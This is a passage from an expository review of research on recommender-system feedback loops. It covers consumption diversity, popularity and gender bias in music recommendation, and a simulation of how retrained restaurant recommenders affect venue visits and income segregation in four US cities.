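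The same team revised its interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which used a smaller Amazon sample and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. When the team followed each adoption rate over time, individual diversity declined in every case. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the run again suggested that recommendations make individual consumption more diverse, but the team calls this apparent gain illusory.

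Recommendations can't be the main reason diversity declined, because it followed a similar path at every adoption rate, including zero. Even without recommendations, a list drawn largely from past purchases could produce the decline. Measuring the effect of recommendations requires comparing shoppers who follow them with shoppers who don't at the same point in time. By that comparison, recommendations made individual consumption more even.

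The Last.fm results confirm the problem with the measure. Under SpectralCF, another graph-based model, listening became more even although the audience for each artist hardly changed. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that people were dividing their plays differently among artists they already knew. On Amazon, full adoption of the same model raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases from 0.71 to 0.95 and more than doubled the overlap between shoppers. On Last.fm, no model raised overlap by more than about 15%, probably because the catalogue was larger and users initially had less in common.

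### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment with real people. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast there. Spotify randomly assigned about half of them to see podcasts that a neural network chose from their music listening and demographic data. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

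Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29%. Listeners became less like each other: the measure of how far their mix of podcast categories differed from the group average rose by 6%. Follows were also less concentrated, with the Gini coefficient for the top 200 podcasts falling from 0.588 to 0.450. But each listener's own choices covered a narrower range. Holtz and colleagues measured this range with Shannon entropy,

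$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's streams in category $c$. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalisation. The drop was nearly the same, 11.3%, in an estimate for people who would have streamed a podcast in either group, so the new listeners that personalisation attracted don't explain it.

The finding about individuals is based on very little listening. The shelf disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, and those who streamed averaged only about 1.5 streams each. With so few streams, entropy depends heavily on how creators label their shows. Someone who streams a single podcast has an entropy of 1.39 if it has four category tags and 0 if it has one. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop came from podcasts with fewer tags.

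The group-level results conflict less with the simulations than they seem to, because the Spotify experiment compares personalised recommendations with a list of hits, whereas the Amazon simulation compares following recommendations with ignoring them. In the 100-user community, too, popularity ranking made randomly paired users more alike than any personalised method did. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix, estimates that replacing the current recommender with a popularity-based one would reduce engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse. By contrast, Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that is much closer to the Amazon simulation. In that experiment, introducing a recommender made sales less diverse overall, while individual diversity stayed the same or rose.

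The podcast experiment can't show what retraining does, because Spotify fixed both sets of recommendations beforehand and did not update them. Most of the effects also shrank quickly once the experiment ended. To measure the feedback loop, a service would have to run two copies of the same model on real users for months, retraining one on its own log and the other on responses to randomly chosen items, as Krauth and colleagues did with simulated users.

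## Music streaming: who loses when popularity steers exposure

Most of the simulation results are averages over a community, and an average can hide a group that does badly. In music, the groups most at risk are listeners with uncommon tastes, who may get recommendations that suit other people better, and artists whom the recommender seldom shows. Researchers have found unequal results for both groups, but it is harder to show that exposure caused the inequality. A model can also serve a listener badly just because few people share that listener's taste.

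### From films to music

The standard way of comparing music listeners comes from a study of film ratings, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019). Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues used a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 people and counted a film as popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings. They labelled the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their histories "niche", the fifth with the largest share "blockbuster-focused" and everyone else "diverse". More than half of the films niche users had rated were unpopular.

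For each group $g$, they calculated the average popularity of the films in users' histories, $GAP_p$, and of the ten films recommended to each user, $GAP_r$. A film's popularity here is the share of all users who rated it. The measure of unwanted popularity is

$$\Delta GAP(g) = \frac{GAP_r(g) - GAP_p(g)}{GAP_p(g)}$$

A $\Delta GAP$ of 0 means that the films recommended to a group are as popular as those it had already chosen. Abdollahpouri and colleagues tuned four standard models to about the same accuracy. All four gave every group a larger share of popular films than its history contained, and niche users had the highest $\Delta GAP$ with every model.

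This result doesn't show that niche users disliked their recommendations. If a site showed everyone the same list, with an average popularity of 30%, $\Delta GAP$ would be 2 for a group whose histories average 10% and 0.5 for a group whose histories average 20%. A history also includes films that the user rated badly, and the ten best films for someone may be better known than the average film they have seen. Some "niche" users may just be heavy users. As a group, they had rated more films than the others, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that people who rate very many films eventually run out of popular ones.

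In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019) repeated the study with 3,000 Last.fm users. They divided the users into three groups of 1,000 according to how closely each person's listening overlapped with that of all Last.fm users. The data covered 352,805 artists, about 90 times the number of films in MovieLens. The models predicted how much each user would play an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table gives the average error of each model's predictions.

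| Model | Low-mainstream | Medium | High-mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and artist averages | 42.99 | 33.93 | 40.73 |
| Similar users | 49.81 | 42.53 | 46.04 |
| Similar users plus averages | 46.63 | 37.62 | 43.28 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 38.52 | 30.56 | 37.31 |

Every model had its largest errors for the low-mainstream group, but errors for the high-mainstream group were only 3% to 8% smaller. Errors for the medium group were much smaller than for either, so a taste for hits doesn't fully explain the differences. Kowald and colleagues think the medium group did best because its members had played more artists, 715 on average against about 500 in the other groups, which gave the models more to learn from.

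*Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) reuses these data and notes that about two-thirds of the artists appear in only one user's history. A model that learns from overlaps between listeners can't predict who else would like such an artist, and this would be true even if no recommender had ever influenced anyone's listening. The table therefore shows unequal service, but it doesn't show that past exposure caused it.

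The popularity result did not hold for music. Kowald and colleagues found no clear difference in $\Delta GAP$ between the groups, except with a model that recommended the most popular artists to everyone. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) later compared music with film and anime. With matrix factorisation, film users with the least interest in popular items had a value of 0.57, against 0.22 for those with the most. The figures were 0.87 and 0.13 for anime, but 0.10 and 0.33 for music, so the push towards popular artists was stronger for listeners who already liked them.

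Kowald attributes the reversal to repeat listening, because the measure counts each artist once no matter how often someone plays them. If someone plays one star 900 times and nine obscure artists once each, 90% of the artists in their history are obscure, but the star accounts for 99% of their plays. The least mainstream listeners still had the worst results in all three domains on the other two measures, prediction error and the match between recommended and past genres.

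Popularity bias can differ by listeners' gender as well as by their taste for hits. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021), four of the seven algorithms tested gave women more popularity-biased recommendations than men.

### Recommendations that aren't popular enough

A recommender can also err in the other direction. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Music, compare the whole spread of popularity in a user's history with the spread in their recommendations. For example, they take the median popularity of the recommended items and calculate what share of the user's history is less popular. A share of 50% means the medians match, and 80% means the recommendations are too popular.

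Schirmer and colleagues tested the sequence model SASRec on two sets of MovieLens ratings, reviews from a beer site and visits to places in Tokyo. The Tokyo recommendations closely matched the popularity of the places users had visited. On the other three datasets, the model tended to recommend items that were less popular than the ones people had chosen, and methods that make everyone's recommendations less popular made the mismatch worse. One of these datasets was MovieLens-1M, on which Abdollahpouri and colleagues had found the opposite with older models and a different measure. Schirmer and colleagues' remedy estimates each user's mismatch and moves the model's internal vector towards or away from popular items to correct it. The remedy treats past choices as the target, so it preserves any distortion that exposure caused in those choices.

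Ratings can add to the effect of popularity. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that high ratings cluster on popular books, films, restaurants and other businesses, a combination they call multifactorial bias. To isolate its effect, they changed the top ratings of popular items to the lowest rating without changing the number of ratings. The recommendations then covered more of the catalogue but were less accurate on the original test data.

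Their fix replaces each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. Suppose one film has 60 fives, 30 fours and 10 threes, and another has 10 fives, 30 fours and 60 threes. Their average ratings are 4.5 and 3.5, but after the conversion both films average about 72 out of 100. With one model on MovieLens, the conversion raised equality of exposure (1 minus the Gini coefficient) by 76% and lowered accuracy (NDCG) by 7.6%. In many other cases accuracy improved too.

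The example also shows a drawback of the conversion, which removes the one-star difference between the films whether it came from conformity or from quality. Mansoury and colleagues measured how evenly the system showed items, but not whether niche users got better recommendations. The conversion also doesn't help models that use only records of whether someone clicked or played an item.

### Do badly served listeners leave?

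Evidence from an actual music service is scarcer. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial service. It classed users as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, and counted anyone with no activity for 30 days as having left. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with about a quarter of the equivalent popular-heavy group. Those who left also tended to click further down the recommendation list, which suggests the ranking suited them less well.

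The comparison can't show whether bad recommendations drove these people away, because occasional users can reach the 70% mark with a few plays and are also more likely to go 30 days without playing anything.

Shashidhar and colleagues offer a model of how the loss could feed on itself. A recommender has to work out from each arriving user's data whether they belong to a mainstream or a niche group. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the potential users, $\alpha_g$ is the chance that one of them turns up and $a_g$ is the share the recommender classifies correctly, then

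$$\frac{d\alpha_g}{dt} = w_g\,\alpha_g\,(2a_g - 1)$$

as long as $\alpha_g$ stays between 0 and 1. A group visits more often if the recommender is right about more than half of its members, and less often otherwise. When niche users visit less, they supply less training data and the recommender gets worse at recognising them. In one simulated setup, both groups stay if the mainstream group makes up 25% of users, but the niche group disappears if the two are equal in size. Being outnumbered is therefore not the only danger, because the result also depends on how distinct the groups' data are. If their average features point in sufficiently different directions, the recommender can keep both.

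When the researchers fitted the model to the music data, it predicted that niche users would eventually drop out. This result illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the equation assumes that people respond to bad recommendations by leaving.

Retaining niche listeners could also help other users. According to *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025), giving extra weight to very active niche users in the BPR loss improved recommendations overall and reduced popularity bias.

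One user study weakens the case that popularity bias makes listeners unhappy. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Ungruh and colleagues in which varying the popularity bias of music recommendations changed people's choices but did not significantly change their satisfaction. Participants noticed the differences in popularity with only one of the two techniques used to adjust it. The survey calls for larger studies. A short test also can't detect boredom that takes months to develop.

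### Women in the rankings

For artists, the most detailed study is *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021), which combines interviews with a simulation. The interviewees were nine musicians, seven of them men, whose careers ranged from regional to international. They mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that services should promote women's music. Some wanted the change to be gradual, because listeners might otherwise resent it and leave.

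Ferraro and colleagues trained a common form of matrix factorisation on the listening histories of 112,291 Last.fm users. They included only solo artists whom a public music database lists as female or male. Women made up 25.4% of the artists recommended, almost exactly their 25.3% share of the users' past listening. But the first woman appeared on average 6.8 places below the top of the list, compared with 0.6 for the first man.

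The gap in rank could arise because the model places women lower or because listeners differ. Suppose 70% of listeners get rankings in which 10% of the artists are women, the other 30% get rankings in which 60% are, and the order within each ranking is random. Women's overall share is then 25%. In a long ranking, the first woman would be 6.5 places below the top on average and the first man 0.5, close to the measured figures, even though gender doesn't affect the order within any ranking. Most listeners would still have to scroll a long way to find a woman, which matters to the artists whatever the cause.

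Popularity isn't a simple explanation for the imbalance either. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended the most popular artists to everyone, women's share rose to 32%, and the first woman usually ranked above the first man. But that method recommended only 336 different artists across all users, compared with 15,194 for matrix factorisation, so a few famous women gained exposure while thousands of lesser-known artists of both sexes lost it.

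Whether 25% is unfair depends on the standard. It matches past listening and slightly exceeds women's 23% share of the solo artists in the data, but some of the musicians wanted an equal split. Past listening is a questionable standard because radio, charts and earlier recommendations helped shape it. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* makes the general point that studies of distorted recommendations rarely explain what good curation would look like.

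To test a remedy, Ferraro and colleagues moved every male artist down the ranking by a fixed number of places. In each of 20 simulated rounds, they added plays to the log as if every user had listened to all ten recommended artists, then retrained the model. A penalty of seven places raised women's share almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening and lowered NDCG by an average of 4.9%. A penalty of 20 places raised the share by more than 6 points, but NDCG fell by 15%. Less re-ranking was needed in later rounds because the model itself had begun to recommend more women.

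This shows that a feedback loop can spread a correction as well as an error. But the simulated users play everything recommended to them, so the result doesn't address the musicians' worry that listeners might object. The loss in accuracy is also uncertain because the test data came from an ordinary log.

### Local artists and income

Another simulation, in *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024), suggests that retraining can harm local music. In a feedback loop run on Last.fm data, most models reduced the share of artists from the user's own country. In the long run, the effect was greatest for users in countries with little data, such as Finland. Some models kept the average shares of local and American music steady but still gave individual users the wrong mix. Because the study follows the same simulated users through repeated retraining, it is better evidence of exposure's effect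 than a single comparison between groups. However, real listeners may look for local music on their own.

Artists who lose exposure can also lose income, since services generally pay them according to how much people play their work. Schirmer and colleagues list reduced revenue among the harms of popularity bias, along with pressure on musicians to make whatever the algorithm rewards, but their experiments don't measure either. Estimating the lost income would require comparing an artist's earnings under two exposure policies. Low earnings alone don't establish a loss, because an artist may have few plays for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

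### Four kinds of loss

Steering exposure by popularity can reduce listeners' enjoyment, their discoveries, artists' income and the future supply of music, but not necessarily all at once. If a service plays a hit instead of an unknown song that the listener would have liked equally well, the listener enjoys the music just as much but misses a discovery, and the unknown artist misses a payment. If that artist then gives up, future listeners will have less music to choose from.

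The best experimental evidence that music listeners lose out is still from Music Lab, where people downloaded fewer songs after the chart was inverted. Downloads and plays are only proxies for enjoyment, though, since people sometimes choose things they later wish they hadn't.

Discovery is easier to test. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes online tests in which a new Spotify podcast recommender increased the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. A service's choice of recommender can therefore change how much people discover. The figure doesn't measure whether listeners were happier with the new shows or small creators benefited.

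The argument about future supply is theoretical. In a model by Srinivasan (2023), attention motivates people to produce, so showing some weak work now can lead to more good work later. Under certain conditions, the platform includes some low-quality content for this reason, but less than would be best for society. Actual changes in supply would be hard to attribute to recommenders alone. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) ask why some national music markets stay diverse while others become formulaic, and consider social influence and institutional gatekeepers alongside algorithms.

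### When accurate predictions make listening worse

Listeners can also enjoy music less because of what a service has already played them. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight describes a model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. It assumes that enjoyment of a style follows an inverted U, because people need some exposure to appreciate the style but tire of it after too much. This effect could not appear in the 100-user community because its users had fixed tastes.

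Suppose a listener rates songs in a familiar style 5 out of 10, and would rate the first four songs in a new style 2, 4, 7 and 9. A service that tests only two songs gets an average of 3 and drops the new style. Testing all four would give an average of 5.5, higher than the familiar style's 5. Knight calls this problem myopia. It can affect even a service that understands how tastes develop, if its tests last weeks and tastes take years to form.

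The other problem is that a service may treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality. If the listener tires of the familiar style and its rating falls to 4, that still beats the 3 on record for the new style, so the service keeps playing the familiar one, predicts a 4 and observes a 4. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the predictions are accurate only while the service keeps doing the same thing. A break might restore the listener's enjoyment, but the service never tries one. The harm comes from playing the same thing repeatedly to one listener, so it could happen with an obscure song as well as a hit.

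Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials. Moderate prediction errors improved long-term enjoyment because they led to fewer recommendations of overplayed items and more of unfamiliar ones, but larger errors made it worse. Salvador notes that a service can get the same benefit without inaccurate predictions by deliberately scheduling variety.

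Knight's model explains how exposure could cause a loss, but it contains no data on real listeners and doesn't estimate how large the loss is. Knight suggests that a modern algorithm might have stopped promoting hip-hop after weak early tests. But hip-hop succeeded even though radio stations neglected it for years, so listeners can develop a taste without help from the dominant channel. A direct test would vary how often people hear an unfamiliar style and track their enjoyment for years, which few companies would find practical.

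### The case for hits

Popular music is often popular because people like it. The best songs in Music Lab rarely did badly, and in three of Schirmer and colleagues' four datasets, users' own choices were more popular than the model's suggestions. A service that suppressed hits for everyone would give other artists more exposure but make some listeners worse off.

Hits also give people something in common to talk about, though personalisation doesn't always discourage conversation. *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement* (Lee and Johar, 2026) reports eleven experiments involving services such as Spotify and TikTok. Personalised content made people with a weak attachment to music or short videos more willing to discuss them, because they enjoyed the content more. It made strongly attached people less willing, apparently because they felt less sure of their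 knowledge of the field. The experiments measured people's intention to talk, so they don't show whether friends who hear different songs end up with less to say to each other.

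## Restaurants in four American cities: what retraining does to venues and to mixing between incomes

Restaurants differ from streamed songs because they have a limited number of tables, customers have to travel to them, and each customer changes the mix of people eating there. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built these features into a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They asked which restaurants keep their customers when a recommender retrains on visits its own recommendations have influenced, and whether people with different incomes still eat in the same places.

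### Three years of eating out

The simulated residents are based on real people. Between October 2016 and March 2017, the company Cuebiq recorded the movements of smartphone users who had agreed to share their location. Weng and colleagues selected people with at least 200 recorded visits, including visits to at least ten different food venues. They sorted these people into quartiles by the median household income of the small census area where each person usually spent the night, then drew equal numbers from each quartile. This gave them 4,000 people each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit, and 8,000 in Chicago. In the first four months, these people visited between 8,946 and 21,852 food venues in each city.

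The simulation keeps the real dates and lengths of residents' trips and changes only where they eat. For each food trip, it draws a maximum distance from the distances people really travelled to reach new places. The recommender then lists the 20 venues it ranks highest among those that are within that distance of the resident's last stop and still have room. A venue is full for the week once its visits reach 1.5 times the number these residents really made to it in the corresponding week. In the main runs, residents always choose from the list and are more likely to pick a venue with a higher score.

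The recommender retrains every week on the previous four months of visits, and the six-month schedules repeat to cover about three years. Weng and colleagues also ran the same simulation with models trained only once, on the real visits. Only the retraining differs between the two simulations, unlike in the 100-user community.

The four algorithms differ in whose visits they use. UR-POI ranks the places a resident has already visited by their number of visits to each. ItemKNN finds venues whose visitors overlap with those of the resident's past venues. UserKNN finds the ten people whose visits are most similar to the resident's and ranks venues by how often those people went. Markov takes the neighbourhood and food type of the resident's last venue and ranks venues by where people in general go next, so it uses little of the resident's own history.

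### Measuring income mixing

The measure of segregation comes from Moro, Calacci and colleagues (2021), in *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities*. Let $t_v$ be the share of a resident's time that they spend at venue $v$, and $m_{vq}$ the share of all visitors' time there that comes from income quartile $q$. Then

$$c_q = \sum_v t_v\,m_{vq}, \qquad S = \tfrac{2}{3}\Big(|c_1 - 0.25| + |c_2 - 0.25| + |c_3 - 0.25| + |c_4 - 0.25|\Big)$$

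$c_q$ is the share of income quartile $q$ among the people the resident encounters. $S$, the resident's experienced income segregation, is 0 if those people are evenly split between the quartiles and 1 if they all come from one.

Suppose someone divides their time equally between a diner and a café. The four income quartiles account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of visitors' time at the diner and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at the café. Across both places, the quartiles make up 40%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the person's company, so $S$ is ⅔ × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.20. If the person stops going to the café, $S$ triples to 0.60, although neither place has changed.

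The formula averages over places before comparing the result with an even split. Someone who divides their time between four restaurants, each used by a different quartile, would therefore score 0 without ever visiting a mixed one. Such cases are probably unusual, since Moro and colleagues found that people with high scores tend to visit places that are themselves segregated. The measure also ignores the time of day, so a café's breakfast and evening customers count as sharing a place even if they never meet, and it doesn't distinguish a conversation between strangers from a waiter serving a banker.

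### Lost venues and segregated residents

The table gives the Boston results for the last six months of the simulation. Accuracy is NDCG for the top 20 venues, measured on real visits from the two months after the training data. Weng and colleagues also ran LightGCN, the graph-based model, and a recommender that picks at random from the venues within reach.

| Boston | Accuracy | Average segregation | Unvisited venues, weekly retraining | Unvisited venues, trained once |
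|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| ItemKNN | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| UserKNN | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Markov | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| LightGCN | 0.180 | 0.224 | 17.8% | not reported |
| Random choice | not reported | 0.163 | 3.0% | not applicable |
| Real visits | not applicable | 0.291 | not reported | not applicable |

A venue counts as unvisited if no simulated resident has been there in the previous three months. Across the four areas, the main algorithms left 21% to 71% of venues unvisited with weekly retraining, compared with 5% to 30% when trained once. Weng and colleagues calculate retraining's share of the unvisited venues by dividing the difference between the two percentages by the percentage with weekly retraining. For UR-POI in Boston, this gives (45.8 − 15.1) / 45.8, or 67%. The share was between 55% and 75% for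 every algorithm in every area.

These percentages are shares of venues, not of visits. Every trip still ends at a restaurant, and the weekly limit lets a venue receive at most twice its real number of visits (rounding up can turn one visit into two). The unvisited venues therefore had at most half of the residents' original visits, even where they made up 71% of all venues.

Each retraining uses only the last four months of data, so a venue with no visits in that time drops out and the recommender can't bring it back. A model trained on a longer history would keep the venue for longer. Weng and colleagues varied the capacity limit, the type of venue and how often residents follow recommendations, but not the length of the history, so they can't tell how much of the loss comes from the feedback and how much from the short history.

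Compared with people's real visits, segregation was 15% to 21% higher under UR-POI, about the same under ItemKNN, and lower under UserKNN and Markov. Retraining accounted for 74% to 79% of the increase under UR-POI and lowered segregation further under UserKNN and Markov, so the choice of algorithm mattered more after three years than at the start.

In every area, the more accurate algorithms also left residents more segregated, but accuracy itself may not be the cause. UR-POI predicts well because people often return to the same places, and these repeat visits also limit whom they mix with. ItemKNN is only 4% to 5% less accurate than UR-POI, and it leaves residents about as segregated as they actually were.

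### Habit and popularity

UR-POI doesn't use anyone else's choices, so a restaurant's popularity with other people can't raise its rank. Other people matter only when they fill a venue up. A resident's set of restaurants can shrink but never grow, and this narrows the range of people they eat alongside. If someone eats out 100 times in four months and has a 2% chance of choosing a particular café each time, there is a 13% chance that they won't go there at all. The café then disappears from their list, and because they always follow the list, they never go back.

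In data on real movements, Moro and colleagues found that people who visited fewer different places tended to be more segregated (a correlation of −0.41, after allowing for their total number of visits). They caution that this does not show cause and effect. Their data also come from Cuebiq and cover the same six months, so the finding is not an independent check.

The same process explains how UR-POI can lose about half the venues even though popularity plays no part in its ranking. Suppose each regular customer independently has a 50% chance of dropping a restaurant over the three years. A restaurant with one regular then has a 50% chance of losing all its customers, while one with ten has only a 0.1% chance, so popular venues are less likely to disappear.

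With UserKNN and Markov, popularity does affect the ranking, and each week's retraining reinforces that effect. By the end, the overlap between residents' visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times as high as in reality. The earlier simulations of feedback loops produced the same popularity-driven exposure. It reduces segregation and empties other restaurants largely because people from every income quartile end up in the same few places.

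LightGCN also learns from other people and leaves Boston residents about as segregated as UserKNN does, but it concentrates visits less, with 18% of venues unvisited instead of 62%. Random choice would be of little use for finding a good restaurant, but it leaves fewer venues unvisited and residents less segregated than either method, so a city doesn't need to send everyone to the same restaurants to mix incomes.

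Removing popularity from UserKNN's scores would address the cause of the crowding, but UR-POI has no popularity term to remove. UR-POI's log is still confounded by exposure, because a resident's repeat visits partly reflect what the algorithm put on their list.

### Which neighbourhoods and residents lose

Weng and colleagues compared unvisited venues across neighbourhoods, pooling all four areas and algorithms. The strongest predictor was how busy a neighbourhood already was. An increase of one standard deviation in its density of visits (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with 48% lower odds that a venue would go unvisited, compared with 8% lower odds for the same increase in median income. If 40% of venues went unvisited in an average neighbourhood, about 26% would in one that was a standard deviation busier, and about 38% in one that was a standard deviation richer. Losses are therefore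 concentrated in quiet neighbourhoods, and the extra loss in poorer ones is small after accounting for activity. Venues were also somewhat less likely to go unvisited in neighbourhoods with more families or farther from the city centre. Racial diversity made no clear difference.

The poorest quartile of residents was the most segregated under every algorithm, as it was in the real data. In Boston, its average rose from 0.360 to 0.413 under UR-POI. Weng and colleagues emphasise that this quartile already had the fewest chances to mix with people on other incomes. But in their figures, the increase was larger for the richest quartile in all four areas, including Boston, where its average rose from 0.256 to 0.322. UR-POI made everyone more segregated but slightly narrowed the gap between the poorest and the richest.

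### Giving quieter restaurants a lift

The proposed remedy, tail-boost, leaves the algorithm as it is and adjusts its scores before making the list:

$$\text{new score} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,b$$

Here $a$ is the algorithm's own score for a venue and $b$ is a bonus that shrinks as the venue gets busier. The bonus is based on $1/\log(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of residents who went there in the previous four months. Both $a$ and $b$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the busiest venue within reach has $a = 1$ and the quietest has $a = 0.4$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the busiest gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 and the quietest gets 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so the quietest ranks above the busiest.

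Weng and colleagues tested the method in Boston. For each algorithm, they looked for the strongest setting that reduced accuracy by no more than 15%, and ran one simulation.

| Boston, with tail-boost | Accuracy lost | Change in unvisited venues | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 11.3% | −58.3% | −7.0% |
| ItemKNN | 13.7% | −54.3% | −14.2% |
| UserKNN | 13.5% | −75.4% | −3.6% |
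| Markov | 14.5% | −73.4% | +1.1% |

Under UserKNN, the share of unvisited venues would fall from 62% to about 15%. Most of this drop came at mild settings that reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas segregation usually fell only at stronger settings. Tail-boost also helps under UR-POI, where it can make a resident's less-visited places more likely to stay on their list.

For a platform that uses UR-POI, however, switching to ItemKNN would be a better choice than applying tail-boost. In Boston, the switch reduces accuracy by 4% and brings unvisited venues down to 21% and segregation to 0.283. Tail-boost reduces UR-POI's accuracy by 11% and brings unvisited venues to about 19% and segregation to about 0.328.

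Mixing between incomes could send people to venues where they feel out of place. To check this, Weng and colleagues measured the share of a resident's venues where people from the resident's own income quartile accounted for at least half of the other visitors' time. At the settings in the table, the share fell by 7.9% under ItemKNN and rose under the other three algorithms. The share reflects only who else spends time at a venue, and the study did not ask residents how they felt.

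Weng and colleagues also tried xQuAD, a method that matches the share of less popular venues in each person's recommendations to the share in their own history. It had little effect on the number of unvisited venues, which changed by between an 8.7% reduction and a 0.9% increase. Most people had rarely been to less popular venues, so lists that matched their history contained few of them. The popularity-matching remedy for SASRec might have the same weakness in a feedback loop.

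The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the test measures how well an algorithm predicts where people went before it made recommendations to them. Recommending a restaurant that someone would have liked but had never found doesn't improve the score. The simulation also doesn't measure food quality, so it can't show whether diners gain or lose from tail-boost, or whether the restaurants that disappeared deserved more customers.

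### How much depends on the assumptions

In the main runs, residents follow a recommendation on every food trip, which no real population does. When they don't follow one, the simulation sends them to the restaurant they really visited, so lower adoption automatically protects venues. If a restaurant had four real visits in three months and residents follow recommendations 75% of the time, the chance that all four visits go elsewhere is 0.75⁴, or 32%. At 25% adoption, it is 0.4%. In Boston, lower adoption left fewer venues unvisited under every algorithm, but the algorithms ranked the same by segregation at 25%, 50% and 75%. The ranking is therefore a firmer result than the claim that at least a fifth of venues disappear.

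Boston's sample is also small, with 4,000 residents representing an area of about 4.6 million people, so a restaurant that disappears from the simulation may still have plenty of customers. Chance also has a much larger effect in a small sample. A venue that these residents together visit once every four months on average has a 47% chance of getting no visits in any three-month period, with or without a recommender. Weng and colleagues don't report how many venues went unvisited over three months of real behaviour. Comparing retrained models with models trained once partly corrects for this, but random losses become permanent only with retraining, so a small sample may also exaggerate the effect of retraining.

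The schedules date from before the pandemic changed where many people work and eat. They run from October to March and are repeated for three years, so they include no summers, and nobody moves house or changes jobs. No new restaurants open either. People in 2016 could already use online maps and reviews to choose a restaurant, so the "real visits" don't show where people would go without recommendations. The direction of the habit effect probably doesn't depend on the year, but the percentages may.

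These data assign people the income level of their census area, so a student and a surgeon who live in the same area count as equally rich. According to *Varying relationships between experienced income segregation and travel behaviour*, these areas are the smallest for which both income and mobility data exist, which makes it hard to measure income more precisely. The error affects every algorithm, so comparisons between algorithms are more reliable than the absolute levels of segregation. But the people selected are not typical residents, because they all carried a phone that shared its location, went out often and had an identifiable home. The method identifies homes by where people spend the night, which works badly for night workers.

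*The Urban Impact of AI* (Mauro and Pappalardo, 2025) describes an earlier simulation, without capacity limits, of visits to venues in New York and Tokyo. In it, recommenders increased the variety of places each person visited but concentrated visits on popular venues. The concentration agrees with the popularity effect in the four American areas. The increase in variety is the opposite of what UR-POI does, which is further evidence that habit and popularity are separate problems.

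### What European platforms have to assess

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider the design of recommender systems, and PPC Land's *Systemic risk* lists testing and adapting these systems among the measures a platform can take in response. Weekly retraining changes a recommender's behavior without a launch, so platforms would have to use the yearly assessment to identify gradual effects like those in the simulation.

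Google Maps, which falls under the law, has an audience of more than 288 million people a month in the EU, according to Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025). For businesses, the chapter on Maps focuses on fake reviews, false listings and extortion by people who post bad reviews and demand money to remove them. It doesn't discuss retraining or restaurants that lose visits because the system stops recommending them. The closest risk the report lists is that some groups contribute too little content, which could harm minority businesses. Google also argues that a recommender that works properly should reduce risk by promoting a variety of topics and sources, but the report doesn't measure how visits to venues change over time.

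Other platforms' reports are hard to compare with it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reviewed the first set of reports, from 19 platforms and search engines, and found that they lacked consistent definitions and measures. Outside researchers can't yet make up for this because, as Mauro and Pappalardo point out, only the companies can observe the whole loop of recommendations, visits and retraining. In July 2025, the EU published detailed rules for giving approved researchers access to platform data.

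## Weighting by the chance of exposure: the Cornell experiments

Tail-boost promotes quiet restaurants without estimating how likely each one was to appear on anyone's list. A widely used family of corrections starts from that probability. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, Cornell University, 2016) adapted the idea from medical statistics and survey research.

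### A film as a drug

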